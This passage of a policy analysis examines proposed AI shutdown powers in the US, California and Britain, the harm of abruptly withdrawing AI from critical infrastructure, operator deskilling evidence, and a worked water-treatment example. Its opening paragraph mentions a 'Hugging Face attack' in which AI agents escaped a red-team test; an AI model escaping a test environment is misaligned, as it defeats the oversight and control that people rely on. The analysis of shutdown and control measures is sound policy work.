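In other respects the trigger is narrower than the sponsors suggest. Lieu's office says the bill addresses both the Hugging Face attack and the problem behind the June order against Anthropic's models. But the Commerce Department issued that order because of what the models could do, and a dangerous capability isn't a covered incident. Critics have noted that the exemption for structured tests may exclude the Hugging Face attack. Broadband Breakfast adds that the attack involved a model OpenAI had not released. Supporters could reply that the test ended when the agents escaped, since the draft defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. A court might agree, but Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence to the bill.

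### What a company must be able to do

Every covered company would need four abilities: to stop the model from running, to end all user access, to suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and to shut the system down. Suspending accounts is the most useful of these for infrastructure, because if one customer's agent goes out of control, the company can cut off that customer and leave the hospitals and waterworks connected. Suspending an account won't help when the fault is in the model itself.

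The company would also have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it. After an emergency order, it would have to preserve the model weights and operating records "as soon as practicable", tell users about the order and how it might affect them, and confirm to the Secretary that it has complied, which CISA would then check. The company would need the weights to restore the service if the alarm proved false.

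A company could face fines of up to $2 million a day for breaking the act's ordinary rules and up to $20 million a day for breaking its emergency provisions. When setting a fine, the Secretary must consider, among other things, whether the company tried in good faith to comply. A trivial violation doesn't count if the company corrects it within 30 days.

### The gap between "consider" and "proportionate"

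Lieu's office says the act would "establish a graduated response framework", from a slowdown to a full shutdown. But the draft only requires the Secretary to consider making companies build in gentler measures when writing the rules on shutdown capability. These measures include throttling the system, disabling one of its capabilities, and moving an operation that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version of the model. The Secretary must also consider the risk that such a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

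A duty to consider has some legal force, because a court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored something Congress told it to weigh. But the Secretary could consider backups, decide they cost too much, and leave them out of the rule. Companies would then have to maintain only the four blunt abilities.

The emergency clause has a different test. The Secretary may order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". This ties the order to the harm from leaving the system on and does not mention the harm from withdrawing it. A good official would consider both, and a court might read "proportionate" to include side effects, as lawyers often do in other fields. But the clause does not require anyone to consider the harm from withdrawal, and the duty to consider critical infrastructure applies to the rules that officials write beforehand.

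The Secretary could still order a company to move its customers to an older model, since the list of permitted actions isn't exhaustive. But if the rules never required the company to keep an older model ready, it may not have one to move them to.

Suppose the Secretary orders a full shutdown at noon on a Monday, and the invented waterworks with the slow crew loses its AI at once. Its tanks run out at midnight, and the crew doesn't get the plant running properly until eight the next morning. The AI company has until noon on Wednesday to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and silence counts as a refusal. If both use all their time, the company gets its first answer the following Monday, six days after the town went a night without clean water. The company may also petition the federal appeals court in Washington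 within 60 days of the order. The draft does not address whether the court could suspend the order while it hears the case.

The rule on reconsideration is easy to defend. If a petition suspended the order, a company could keep a dangerous system running for a week by filing one. The trouble is what the draft fails to provide for the people on the other end:

- **Warning.** The company must notify users once it has received an order, and only "to the extent practicable". The draft sets no minimum delay before the system stops. A plant that bought its AI through another software firm may hear last, because the developer may not know that the plant exists.
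- **A hearing.** Only the company that received the order may ask for reconsideration or use the draft's route to the appeals court. The waterworks, which knows how much water is in its tanks, has no equivalent right.
- **An end date.** An order doesn't expire, and the draft sets no conditions for lifting it. A crew that can run the plant by hand for a night may have to do so for months.
- **A fallback.** Nothing in the draft requires a plant to prepare one.

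The fines also encourage companies to cut off too many customers. A company that delays to protect a hospital risks a fine of $20 million a day, while the draft contains no penalty for cutting off more customers than the order requires. In June Anthropic cut everyone off because it couldn't separate foreign users from Americans, and a company facing these fines would have reason to do the same.

These gaps undermine the supporters' claim that the bill allows for the harm, but not the case for a shutdown power. Congress could turn the duty to consider backups into a duty to provide them, and later proposals for graded corrections show how such an order could work.

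In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-ranking post, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on 3 January. Otherwise the sponsors would have to introduce it again. The next Congress should be friendlier to the bill, with Democratic majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and of 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). But President Trump has rejected new AI regulation, and neither majority could override a veto without Republican votes.

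### California's two attempts

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required developers of certain powerful models to maintain the ability to carry out a full shutdown promptly, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. Its final text also required developers to consider the risk that a full shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. That clause placed the duty on the company carrying out the shutdown, whereas the House draft places it on an official writing rules perhaps years earlier. California's timing is better because the company would know which model it was stopping and could find out who was using it. But the clause only required developers to consider the harm, so they could have complied without keeping a backup.

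Newsom's executive order of 18 September 2026 reopened the question but did not require anyone to install a switch. It directed two state agencies to consult experts and recommend changes to the law by 16 November. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that the recommendations could be the basis for a special legislative session. Newsom announced the experts five days after the order, in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026).

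Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) lists four subjects for the recommendations. Independent auditors would work inside AI laboratories, outside bodies would verify the companies' safety documents, and the state would treat loss of control as a reportable incident. The fourth subject is a kill switch, which an independent organisation would continually check to confirm that it works.

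That last requirement goes further than the House draft, in which CISA checks compliance after an order. An untested switch may fail when officials need it. But if inspectors tested only whether the model stops, they would pass a switch that leaves a hundred waterworks without a dosing system. They could also check whether customers' fallbacks start, though this isn't among the published subjects.

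Congress may also limit what California can do. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, another House bill, would bar states from adding obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast. Those categories appear to cover three of Newsom's four subjects, but not the kill switch. One of the bill's sponsors has since outlined a version that would let states keep stricter laws.

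### The British amendment

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed adding shutdown powers to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. His amendment, set out in the UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), would let regulations give a minister the power to shut down an AI system or an entire data centre. Eleven MPs backed it, including Labour members, two Conservatives and one from Plaid Cymru.

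The amendment has no threshold for revenue or computing power. An AI system counts if it is available to many people in the United Kingdom or to operators of essential services, so a small program that predicts chlorine demand could qualify if it runs in a data centre. But the minister can use the power only in an emergency, with reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system has caused or contributed to a compromise of important networks and that this poses a catastrophic risk. Large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure is one of the catastrophes the amendment lists.

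The supporters' argument is clearest here, because danger to essential services is itself a ground for the shutdown. But the minister would not have to weigh the disruption the shutdown would cause. This is a serious omission because the power covers whole data centres, and a single one may host the dangerous system alongside a hospital's records and the software of several water companies.

The amendment does add one useful measure that the House draft lacks. Data centre operators would have to hold regular exercises to make sure they could receive a shutdown order safely and carry it out. If the waterworks and hospitals took part, the exercises would also shorten their takeover times, but the amendment doesn't require them to.

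Its other safeguards are weaker than they look. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of an order and try to arrange a debate. The text provides for written notice of action already taken. Both this notice and the court's power to award compensation apply to enforcement against operators who break the rules, and an operator who simply obeys the first order gets no such rights. TechRound, citing Computer Weekly, describes broader protections, saying operators would get notice before a shutdown wherever possible and could challenge it in the High Court.

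According to TechRound, Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, a campaign group that backed the amendment, wrote on X that Britain isn't truly sovereign over AI if it cannot "pull the plug" when AI threatens national security on its soil. Nik Kairinos, who runs the company RAIDS AI, supports the idea but wants shutdown to be a last resort. He argues that by the time an AI system needs switching off entirely, people have already missed the warning signs. An early warning could also give a waterworks time to bring in its crew.

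The government had not approved the amendment when TechRound reported on it. The House of Commons debated it on 16 June 2026 as part of a large group of proposals, as Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records. By 21 August the bill was before the House of Lords, where peers proposed further changes, listed in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026).

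The bill already included a broader power for the government. The minister Kanishka Narayan told a Commons committee in February that Part 4 would let the Secretary of State issue directions on national security grounds, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026). In his brief description, he did not say whether such a direction could stop an AI model, or what would happen to the services that depend on it.

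## The case for limiting dependence on AI in the first place

Critics and supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act mostly assume that officials could use a shutdown power if they had one. A third group doubts this. If a town can no longer get clean water without an AI system, shutting the system off also cuts off the clean water. Everyone involved would know this beforehand, so no official would dare use the power. On this view, the decision that matters comes years earlier, when a plant installs the AI and its managers choose which other ways of running the plant to keep.

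A bank is too big to fail when its collapse would ruin so many other people that a government will rescue it whatever it has done. An AI system could reach the same position even if it obeyed every command to stop, because stopping it would do too much harm. The people who rely on it would also have good reason to fight the order. A hospital would object on behalf of its patients and a utility on behalf of its customers, and the developer would support them because it profits from customers who can't leave.

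### How a plant comes to depend on its AI

Few managers set out to make a plant dependent on AI. They get there through a series of savings, each sensible at the time.

Suppose the invented waterworks installs an AI system to set its chemical doses and at first changes nothing else. The crew can take over in 10 hours and the tanks hold 12 hours of water, so losing the AI harms nobody. The AI works well, leaving the night shift with little to do, so the company cuts it. A few years later the operators who used to set doses by hand retire, and their replacements have only watched the AI do it. The company then scraps its old dosing controllers to save on maintenance. Finally, it rebuilds its pumping schedule around the AI's demand forecasts, which lets it keep less water in the tanks.

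The table gives invented figures for each step, again counting each hour without clean water as $100,000 of harm. The last column shows how likely a $50 million accident must be before switching off a suspect AI is worth the harm.

| What the company does | Takeover time | Buffer time | Harm from abrupt withdrawal | Break-even chance of accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installs the AI, keeps crew and controllers | 10 hours | 12 hours | none | zero |
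| Cuts the night shift | 14 hours | 12 hours | $200,000 | 0.4% |
| Loses the operators who dosed by hand | 20 hours | 12 hours | $800,000 | 1.6% |
| Scraps the old controllers | 36 hours | 12 hours | $2.4 million | 4.8% |
| Keeps less water in the tanks | 36 hours | 6 hours | $3 million | 6% |

At the start, the company could switch the AI off on the slightest suspicion. By the end, it should tolerate any risk of disaster below 6 per cent, even though the AI is no safer. The threshold rose because of the savings, and serving more customers would not have changed it.

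Each year without a failure also makes the reserve look more wasteful, so the plant with the most reliable AI may end up with the weakest fallback. An emergency shutdown order would not leave the company time to rebuild that fallback. Restoring the night shift might take a few months, and training operators and replacing the controllers could take years.

The example also shows a weakness in the third view. Most of the harm comes from savings the company made after it installed the AI, so an inspection at installation could not have caught them. A rule that applied only at installation would also miss built-in AI and shadow AI, which managers never chose to install.

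### Proving that people can run the plant

One proposal would require chemical and petrochemical plants to keep testing for dependence after the AI is installed. Staff would have to show in drills that they could run the plant for 72 hours without AI and keep errors within agreed limits.

In most of these plants, AI gives advice or adjusts set-points, but in a few it has had more control. Yokogawa and JSR, two Japanese companies, let an AI system control part of a chemical plant for 35 days. The safety systems would still bring such a plant to a safe state if the AI failed. The proposal addresses the risk that the crew will forget how to run the plant, even if they keep their override buttons and manuals.

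The plant would list in advance the signs that require it to switch the AI off or limit it to giving advice, such as corrupted sensor readings or swings in the process after the AI changes a setting. An operator at the console could act on these signs without waiting for the team that looks after the AI, and the shift supervisor would decide how long to leave it off. In each drill, the plant would measure people's errors and the time they took to steady the process, perhaps against a target of 30 minutes. It would also record how many of the staff had ever taken part. After a real failure, the AI would at first only advise while people ran the plant, and managers would check that staff could still recognize and reject wrong advice.

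A drill of this kind measures takeover time, which plant staff would otherwise have to guess. But the proposal's only support is an imagined exercise. In it, the crew of a distillation column expects to steady the column within 15 to 30 minutes but may take considerably longer. One junior operator has seen how to run the column with the AI off only in training slides.

A regulator could make the test a condition of installing AI and repeat it every year, which would catch the later savings too. A plant could still pass the test and fail in a real shutdown, because the crew would know that the drill was coming and the manager could put the best people on shift. An emergency order under the House draft also has no end date, so a plant that can manage 72 hours might fail in the second week. The regulator must also be able to act when a plant fails the test. If the town already depends on the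 AI, an inspector would have the same difficulty ordering it off as an official with a shutdown power. The test therefore works best while the old crew and controllers are still there.

### Do people lose the skill to take over?

The proposal assumes that people lose skills they don't use. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument for this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to the operator, who ends up watching the machine and taking over when it fails. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge argued that this timing fades without use, so an expert who has only watched a screen for years may be a beginner again. The operator usually has to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires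 more skill than running the process on an ordinary day.

It also takes time to find out what a process is doing. Operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who takes over in an emergency can't do that. Having a person monitor the automated system is a poor substitute, because even someone highly motivated can't stay focused for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens.

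Bainbridge described a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on operator training. She suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, if managers wouldn't take that seriously, practice on a simulator. For failures too fast for anyone to respond to, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process. The strictest form of the third view applies the same rule to AI.

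Her argument has held up well, but there are few measurements from plants. *Combating Worldwide Effects of Automation on Workforce Competency*, from SIOP, a society of workplace psychologists, says automation has taken over much of the console operator's job in petrochemical plants. It warns that managing an automated task often erodes skill in the long term, but this is practitioners' judgement rather than a measured result.

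The closest thing to a plant experiment was a study of engineering students, which Dave Strobhar, founder of the Center for Operator Performance, described in Chemical Processing's *Study Reveals Advanced Process Control Can Degrade Operator Skills* (2023). The centre asked James Henry of Lamar University to study advanced process control, software that continually adjusts a plant's settings to improve its performance. Henry spent about three weeks teaching the students to run a debutaniser, a column that separates butane from heavier liquids, and they reached an accuracy of about 60 per cent. After a week with the software running the column, they had lost about a tenth of their skill, and after two weeks their accuracy had fallen to about 30 per cent. It then levelled off, however long the software ran.

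Students with three weeks' training may forget much faster than operators with twenty years' experience. Strobhar expects working operators to show the same pattern with different numbers, but his account is second-hand and the software was not necessarily AI. If he is right, some plants already hold practice sessions, turning the software off for a week at a time, but hold them too rarely to maintain a skill that fades within two weeks. He suggests that an hour in a shift might work, though he has no data on how much practice is enough. Nobody appears to have published measurements of working plant operators before and after they lost an AI system.

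The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025). The AI marked possible growths on the doctor's screen, but it was used only on some days. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 that the same 19 doctors did without it in the three months after.

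The share of examinations in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. All four centres saw a decline, and it remained when the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Every doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

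The study can't establish that the AI caused the decline. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London said this extra work could have left the doctors tired or short of time. He also asked whether such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, or had only changed their habits on the days without AI. The number of advanced adenomas (the kind most likely to become cancer) per examination hardly changed.

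Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter to the journal under the same title, accepted the result but disagreed that it was alarming. They argued that doctors who can rely on a tool for one task may give more attention to others, such as inspecting the whole bowel wall, and that this becomes unsafe only when a hospital fails to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. They want hospitals to measure performance with and without AI separately and to schedule regular practice with it off, much like the 72-hour proposal for chemical plants. The Polish researchers replied that their work was meant to generate hypotheses and called for better trials.

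A newer study found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics before, during and after their use of AI, and measured how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres wide across 5,013 examinations. The six experienced doctors did so in 28.3 per cent of examinations before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 per cent. Neither group's rate afterwards differed significantly from its rate before AI.

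The Norwegian study has its own weaknesses. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations after the AI was removed. The less experienced group was also gaining experience throughout, which could hide some loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish doctors still used AI on some days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it completely. The loss of skill may therefore fade once people have to work without AI all the time.

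That would be reassuring for a staged withdrawal but less so for an abrupt one, because the Norwegian figures are averages over the whole period after the AI was removed and could hide a bad first week. A hospital can recover over the following months, but a plant with twelve hours of water in its tanks has to get through the first night. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study, the Polish one. It is reasonable to fear that operators will be unable to take over, but nobody knows how large the skill loss would be at a plant.

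### What it costs to hold back

Reserve staff and old controllers cost money every year, and the plant may never need them. Suppose the invented waterworks loses its AI without notice once in ten years. With the slow crew, each loss does $800,000 of harm, so a practised crew saves an average of $80,000 a year. When the company only suspected a fault, practice would also have spared it the $500,000 expected cost of leaving the AI on. If such a fault appears once in ten years, that is worth another $50,000 a year. Drills that cost less than $130,000 a year would pay for themselves, but four extra operators on full salaries probably would not.

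Strobhar says practising on the real plant can be very expensive once managers work out what the software would have earned while it was off. Some batch factories have become so complex that the people who run them accept they can no longer do so by hand. A simulator or a refresher course would cost less than practising on the plant. Marina Klostermann, a researcher quoted by Ruhr University Bochum (2022), says even minor measures, such as watching a video, can help, though less experienced employees gain more from hands-on practice.

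Aviation and shipping have well-established refresher courses, but the chemical industry has no comparable standard, according to *What should I do now?*, a 2025 study of refresher training. In one of the study's two trials, 24 trainee chemical technicians practised emergencies in virtual reality, made fewer errors and reacted faster. Refresher courses seem to be a cheap way to maintain particular skills, but a trainee who can handle a simulated emergency may not be able to run a plant for three days without AI.

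Voluntarily limiting dependence on AI also puts a company at a competitive disadvantage. A company that keeps a reserve crew to run its plant without AI pays wages that its rival doesn't, and customers won't notice the difference until the AI fails. Limiting dependence therefore requires a rule that binds every plant in an industry, or a public owner willing to pay for the crew.

A more serious objection is that turning down a better system also hurts people. Budzyń and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. A hospital that refuses the AI for fear of losing it would miss those growths every day. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* points out that nobody has followed patients for long enough to know whether the extra detections reduce deaths, so it is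 uncertain how many lives would be lost.

If the AI adds G of benefit on each day it works and its absence does D of harm on each day it doesn't, refusing it is right only when the share of days without it exceeds

G ÷ (G + D).

With a gain of 8.1 points and the Polish loss of 6 points, the threshold is 57 per cent. No hospital would keep an AI system that was out of action more than half the time, so on these figures the risk of losing skill is no reason to refuse the AI. The true gain may be smaller, because the Polish researchers suspect that trials exaggerate it: the doctors who worked without AI for comparison had also grown used to having it. In the researchers' own centres, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, no improvement on the 28.4 per cent found before it was introduced.

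At a plant, the threshold can be much lower. If a day without the AI does a hundred times as much harm as a day with it does good, the threshold falls to about 1 per cent, or three and a half days a year. A single long shutdown could exceed that. The case for holding back is therefore strong where AI slightly improves a service whose loss would be a disaster, and it weakens the more the AI helps and the better people can cope without it. A shortage of skilled people complicates the choice. Strobhar argues that advanced process control performs like an experienced operator at all hours, and a plant whose experienced operators are retiring may lack a good crew even if it refuses the software.

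### Where the three views part

Critics of shutdown powers, their supporters and people who want to limit dependence can all accept that an abrupt withdrawal may hurt people. They disagree, or ought to, on four questions:

- How large is the harm, and how fast does it arrive? The critics' case is strongest if many plants would hurt people within hours of losing their AI. If most have days to spare, officials can stop a suspect system and crews can still take over in time.
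- How far does preparation reduce the harm, and at what cost? Supporters of shutdown powers need it to be effective and cheap enough for owners to keep up. If it works but owners let it lapse, the case for limiting dependence is stronger.
- Would governments use the power well? Critics expect careless or vindictive orders, and supporters think a statute with clear conditions would prevent most of them. Those who want to limit dependence have a different worry, that officials will be too afraid of the damage to give a justified order.
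- Has the argument from harm weakened oversight or improved it? Opponents of a regulator can use the same warning to block its powers or to obtain longer notice and better backups. If it has mostly blocked them in the past, lawmakers should be wary of hearing it again. If it has mostly produced safer orders, they should welcome it even from companies that stand to gain.

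## What happens at a water treatment plant when the AI stops

Water treatment is a good case for working out how soon withdrawing AI would hurt people, because most plants that draw on a river treat the water in the same order. They add a coagulant, stir the water until the dirt clumps, let the clumps settle, filter out what remains, disinfect the water with chlorine and store it. K-water, South Korea's public water company, uses AI at nearly every step in its Hwaseong plant, so that plant shows what other plants might one day lose.

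### From the river to the filters

According to company slides titled *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025), the AI's tasks include predicting the level in the treated-water tank and adjusting the inlet valves at the intake to match. If its instructions stop and the valves stay where they are, the plant keeps taking in water at the same rate, however much the town is using. The tank may then overflow or run low within hours, but a simple level controller, or an operator watching a gauge, can prevent that.

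Losing the AI matters more at the next step, coagulation. Hwaseong's dosing system measures the river water's temperature, acidity, electrical conductivity and turbidity (cloudiness), sorts the water into one of ten types and predicts the coagulant dose it needs. It has separate models for normal water, heavy rain, high turbidity and algae, and repeats the analysis every one to five minutes. When the AI stops, an ordinary controller can hold the last dose but can't correct it if the river changes, because the effect of a dose appears only after the clumps have formed and settled.

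Operators traditionally find the dose with a jar test. They fill a row of jars with river water, add a different amount of coagulant to each, stir them and see which clears best. *Innovative approaches to greywater micropollutant removal*, a review that covers AI in water treatment, describes the test as slow, expensive and sensitive to changes in the raw water. The procedure at a large plant in Decatur, Alabama, which Qiu, Lv and colleagues followed in *Impact of an Extreme Winter Storm Event on the Coagulation/Flocculation Processes* (2019), takes about an hour and a half from the first stirring to the final sample. Shin says operators take more than 30 minutes to respond to a sudden change in the water. They can save time by starting from a table of doses that worked before.

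Losing the AI does less harm at the other steps before disinfection. The paddles that stir the water can keep turning at the last speed the AI set. When Qiu and colleagues halved the stirring time in their jars, turbidity at 21 °C rose only from 0.32 to 0.34 NTU, the standard unit. At 7 °C it rose from 0.45 to 0.56, so poor mixing matters more in winter. If the sludge collectors miss their schedule, settled dirt builds up, usually over days. The AI also chooses how many filters to run and when. Without it, operators can wash the filters on a fixed schedule or when water backs up above the sand. But even a clean filter works poorly if the water reaching it has had the wrong dose of coagulant.

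### Chlorine and time

An ordinary controller can handle chlorine better than coagulant, because a sensor in the treated water measures the result directly. *AI and Digital Twin Water Treatment Plant*, another set of slides about Hwaseong, makes this contrast. The AI sets the coagulant dose, while a standard feedback controller keeps 0.8 milligrams of chlorine in each litre of treated water. Shin's slides, however, list the chlorine injection rate among the AI's outputs. If that output is only a set-point for a controller, the controller keeps adjusting the pump after the AI stops. If it drives the pump directly, the pump stays at the last rate even when dirtier water uses up more of the chlorine.

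Chlorine also needs time to work, so engineers measure disinfection by CT, the concentration of chlorine left in the water multiplied by the minutes of contact. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates disinfection, and its *Disinfection Profiling and Benchmarking Technical Guidance Manual* (2020) explains the calculation. Contact time is the volume of the tank divided by the flow, multiplied by a baffling factor that allows for some water reaching the outlet sooner than the rest. In one of the manual's examples, a tank without internal walls holds 813 minutes' worth of water at peak flow. Its baffling factor is 0.1, so only 81 of those minutes count as contact time.

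Take an invented plant with a 1,000 m³ contact tank, a flow of 500 m³ an hour and a baffling factor of 0.5, which the EPA calls average. Its contact time is

(1,000 ÷ 500) × 60 × 0.5 = 60 minutes.

With 1.0 mg of chlorine left in each litre, CT is 60. If only 0.5 mg is left, CT is 30.

Whether either figure is enough depends on the germ and on the water's temperature and acidity. *Giardia*, for example, a parasite that causes diarrhoea, withstands chlorine better than viruses do. American plants that use river water must remove or inactivate 99.9 per cent of it, known as 3-log because one parasite in 10³ is left. State regulators typically credit settling and filtration with 2.5-log, so chlorine must supply the remaining 0.5-log by inactivating about 68 per cent of the parasites that get through the filters.

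The EPA publishes tables of the required CT, and Canada uses similar ones. For water at 0.5 °C with a pH of 7.5, the Government of Canada's *Guidelines for Canadian Drinking Water Quality* require a CT of 253 for the full 3-log with 1.0 mg/L of chlorine left, and about 238 with 0.5 mg/L left. Half a log takes a sixth of that, or about 42 and 40, so the invented plant passes with a CT of 60 and fails with 30. The table lists two other ways it could fail in water this cold.

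| What changes | Chlorine left (mg/L) | Flow (m³ an hour) | pH | CT achieved | CT needed | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 | 500 | 7.5 | 60 | 42 | yes |
| Chlorine halves | 0.5 | 500 | 7.5 | 30 | 40 | no |
| Demand rises by half | 1.0 | 750 | 7.5 | 40 | 42 | no |
| Water becomes less acidic | 1.0 | 500 | 8.5 | 60 | 61 | no |

In the last two rows, the chlorine controller is working correctly. An AI that manages pumps and chlorine together might add chlorine ahead of the morning peak. Once it stops, each ordinary controller holds its own target, and an operator has to make that adjustment. It is small, since 1.1 mg/L would be enough in the third row. The EPA's limits on the harmful by-products that chlorine forms apply to yearly averages, so a crew has some room to add extra chlorine for a night.

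Extra chlorine is a poor remedy for a wrong coagulant dose, however, which makes that dose the plant's most important setting to get right. The 0.5-log requirement assumes that settling and filtration have already removed most of the *Giardia*. If they removed none, the plant would need the full CT of 253, or more than four hours' contact at 1.0 mg/L, and it has one hour. The EPA's basic standard for *Cryptosporidium*, another parasite, counts only physical removal.

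### How long the stored water lasts

If operators doubt the water leaving the filters, they can keep it out of the storage tank and supply the town from what they have already treated. If the town uses 500 m³ an hour, 8,000 m³ of stored water lasts 16 hours. If the company must keep 2,000 m³ for fighting fires, the other 6,000 m³ lasts 12 hours, which is the buffer time in the earlier cost comparison. At 750 m³ an hour, that 6,000 m³ lasts eight hours.

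The tank may also be less than full when the AI stops. Waterworks have traditionally refilled their tanks at night, according to *Risk-Aware Pump Control in Water Supply Systems* (2026), a study of automated pumping. The study's model of a conventional operator keeps storage at least 68 per cent full in the early morning, as a reserve for the day. By evening the level can be much lower. If the invented plant's tank is half full and the fire reserve must stay in it, the town has four hours of water.

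That study also assumes that the conventional operator can predict demand perfectly from experience, which is less reasonable for someone who has only watched an AI schedule the pumps.

Stored water helps only if the crew keeps poorly treated water out of the tank. If such water flows in for several hours, the plant may have lost its reserve of safe water as well as its AI, and the operators may not know how far the contamination has spread.

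### A calm day and a storm

Suppose water at the invented plant takes three hours to travel from the coagulant pump to the filters, and the AI stops without notice at six in the evening. In calm weather the river changes little between six and midnight, so the last coagulant dose the AI set is still suitable. The crew has the night, and perhaps several days, to run a jar test and take over the other settings.

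Suppose a storm muddies the river just as the AI stops. The pump keeps adding the calm-weather dose, and cloudy water reaches the filters at nine o'clock. If the crew notices only then, it needs an hour and a half to run a jar test and find the new dose. It changes the dose at 10.30, and properly treated water reaches the filters at 1.30 in the morning. For those four and a half hours, the crew must send the plant's output to waste while the town draws 2,250 m³ from storage.

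A full tank can easily last that long. If the river has changed again in the meantime and the new dose is wrong too, the crew needs another four and a half hours. With 16 hours of stored water, the crew has time for three attempts. With four hours of water, even a correct first attempt comes half an hour too late.

If an alarm on the river sensor had sounded at six, the crew would have had its new dose by 7.30, and the bad water would have lasted an hour and a half instead of four and a half. The takeover time therefore depends a good deal on how soon somebody checks the river and how well that person judges the first dose. If Bainbridge is right, an operator who has only supervised an AI may do both badly.

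The Decatur plant went through a real storm of this kind, with no AI involved. Qiu and colleagues report that on 1 January 2011, rain and a sudden drop in temperature from 21 to 7 °C changed the river overnight. The operators raised the coagulant dose from about 30 milligrams a litre to as much as 86, but the turbidity of the treated water still exceeded 15 NTU, against a limit of 0.30. The plant shut for three days. The event affected tens of thousands of people and caused millions of dollars in losses.

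Qiu and colleagues traced the failure mainly to organic matter that the storm had washed into the river, with the cold making it worse. When they recreated those conditions in jars, 30 milligrams of coagulant a litre left the water at 16.15 NTU, and 90 milligrams brought it down to about 1, still above the limit. They recommended treating the water with permanganate first, raising the coagulant dose, and setting both doses according to the amount of organic carbon in the river.

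An AI could have changed the dose sooner, but only if it recognised the problem. The engineers who built Hwaseong's dosing model considered organic carbon as an input but settled on turbidity, acidity, conductivity and temperature. A model with those inputs would have registered Decatur's mud and cold, but not the organic matter directly. *GVFs in the Real World* (2023), a study of machine learning at a working drinking-water plant, also warns that bad weather can disrupt an AI's forecast of turbidity and lead it to choose a poor dose.

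If a town loses its water after a storm and an AI withdrawal on the same night, the storm may account for much of the harm. A fair estimate of the damage from withdrawal would count only the extra hours of good water the town would have had if the AI had kept running.

### AI control at Hwaseong

Hwaseong can treat 260,000 m³ of water a day, about twenty times as much as the invented plant. K-water tested the AI there from January 2021 to April 2022 and then put it into full operation, according to a visit report by A1-HRD (2025), a training network of Asian water utilities. The American Water Works Association, which also sent a delegation in late 2025, describes an AI that runs the major processes, from inlet valves and chemical dosing to filtration and energy use (AWWA, 2025). K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant* adds that the AI can switch pumps on and off.

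K-water gives little detail about what happens if the AI fails. *AI and Digital Twin Water Treatment Plant* describes the AI's operation as selective, with the staff on duty stepping in when necessary. So people can take over, but neither those slides nor Shin's give a procedure for an AI failure, a takeover time or drill results. A1-HRD reports that the works employs 25 people in teams of four, and that they have little to do with the dosing rates the AI calculates.

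The Blue Dot Network's *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant*, a page from an infrastructure certification scheme, claims as a strength that the AI adjusts to muddy water after heavy rain and so "eliminates reliance on manual intervention during crises". It also credits the project with a 78 per cent gain in labour efficiency. If both claims are right, staff get the least practice at dosing in the weather that would make an abrupt withdrawal of the AI dangerous. It is unclear from the page whether the gain came from cutting jobs or from treating more water with the same staff.

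Judging by K-water's figures for chemical savings, the plant could probably dose its water without AI in ordinary conditions. *AI and Digital Twin Water Treatment Plant* puts the saving at about 4 per cent of the chemicals used, worth 10 million won a year (roughly $7,200 at the exchange rate in Shin's slides). The Blue Dot Network puts it at 14 per cent. Even on that figure, operators who went back to their old dosing table would mostly use more coagulant than they needed. The greater loss would be the AI's speed in bad weather.

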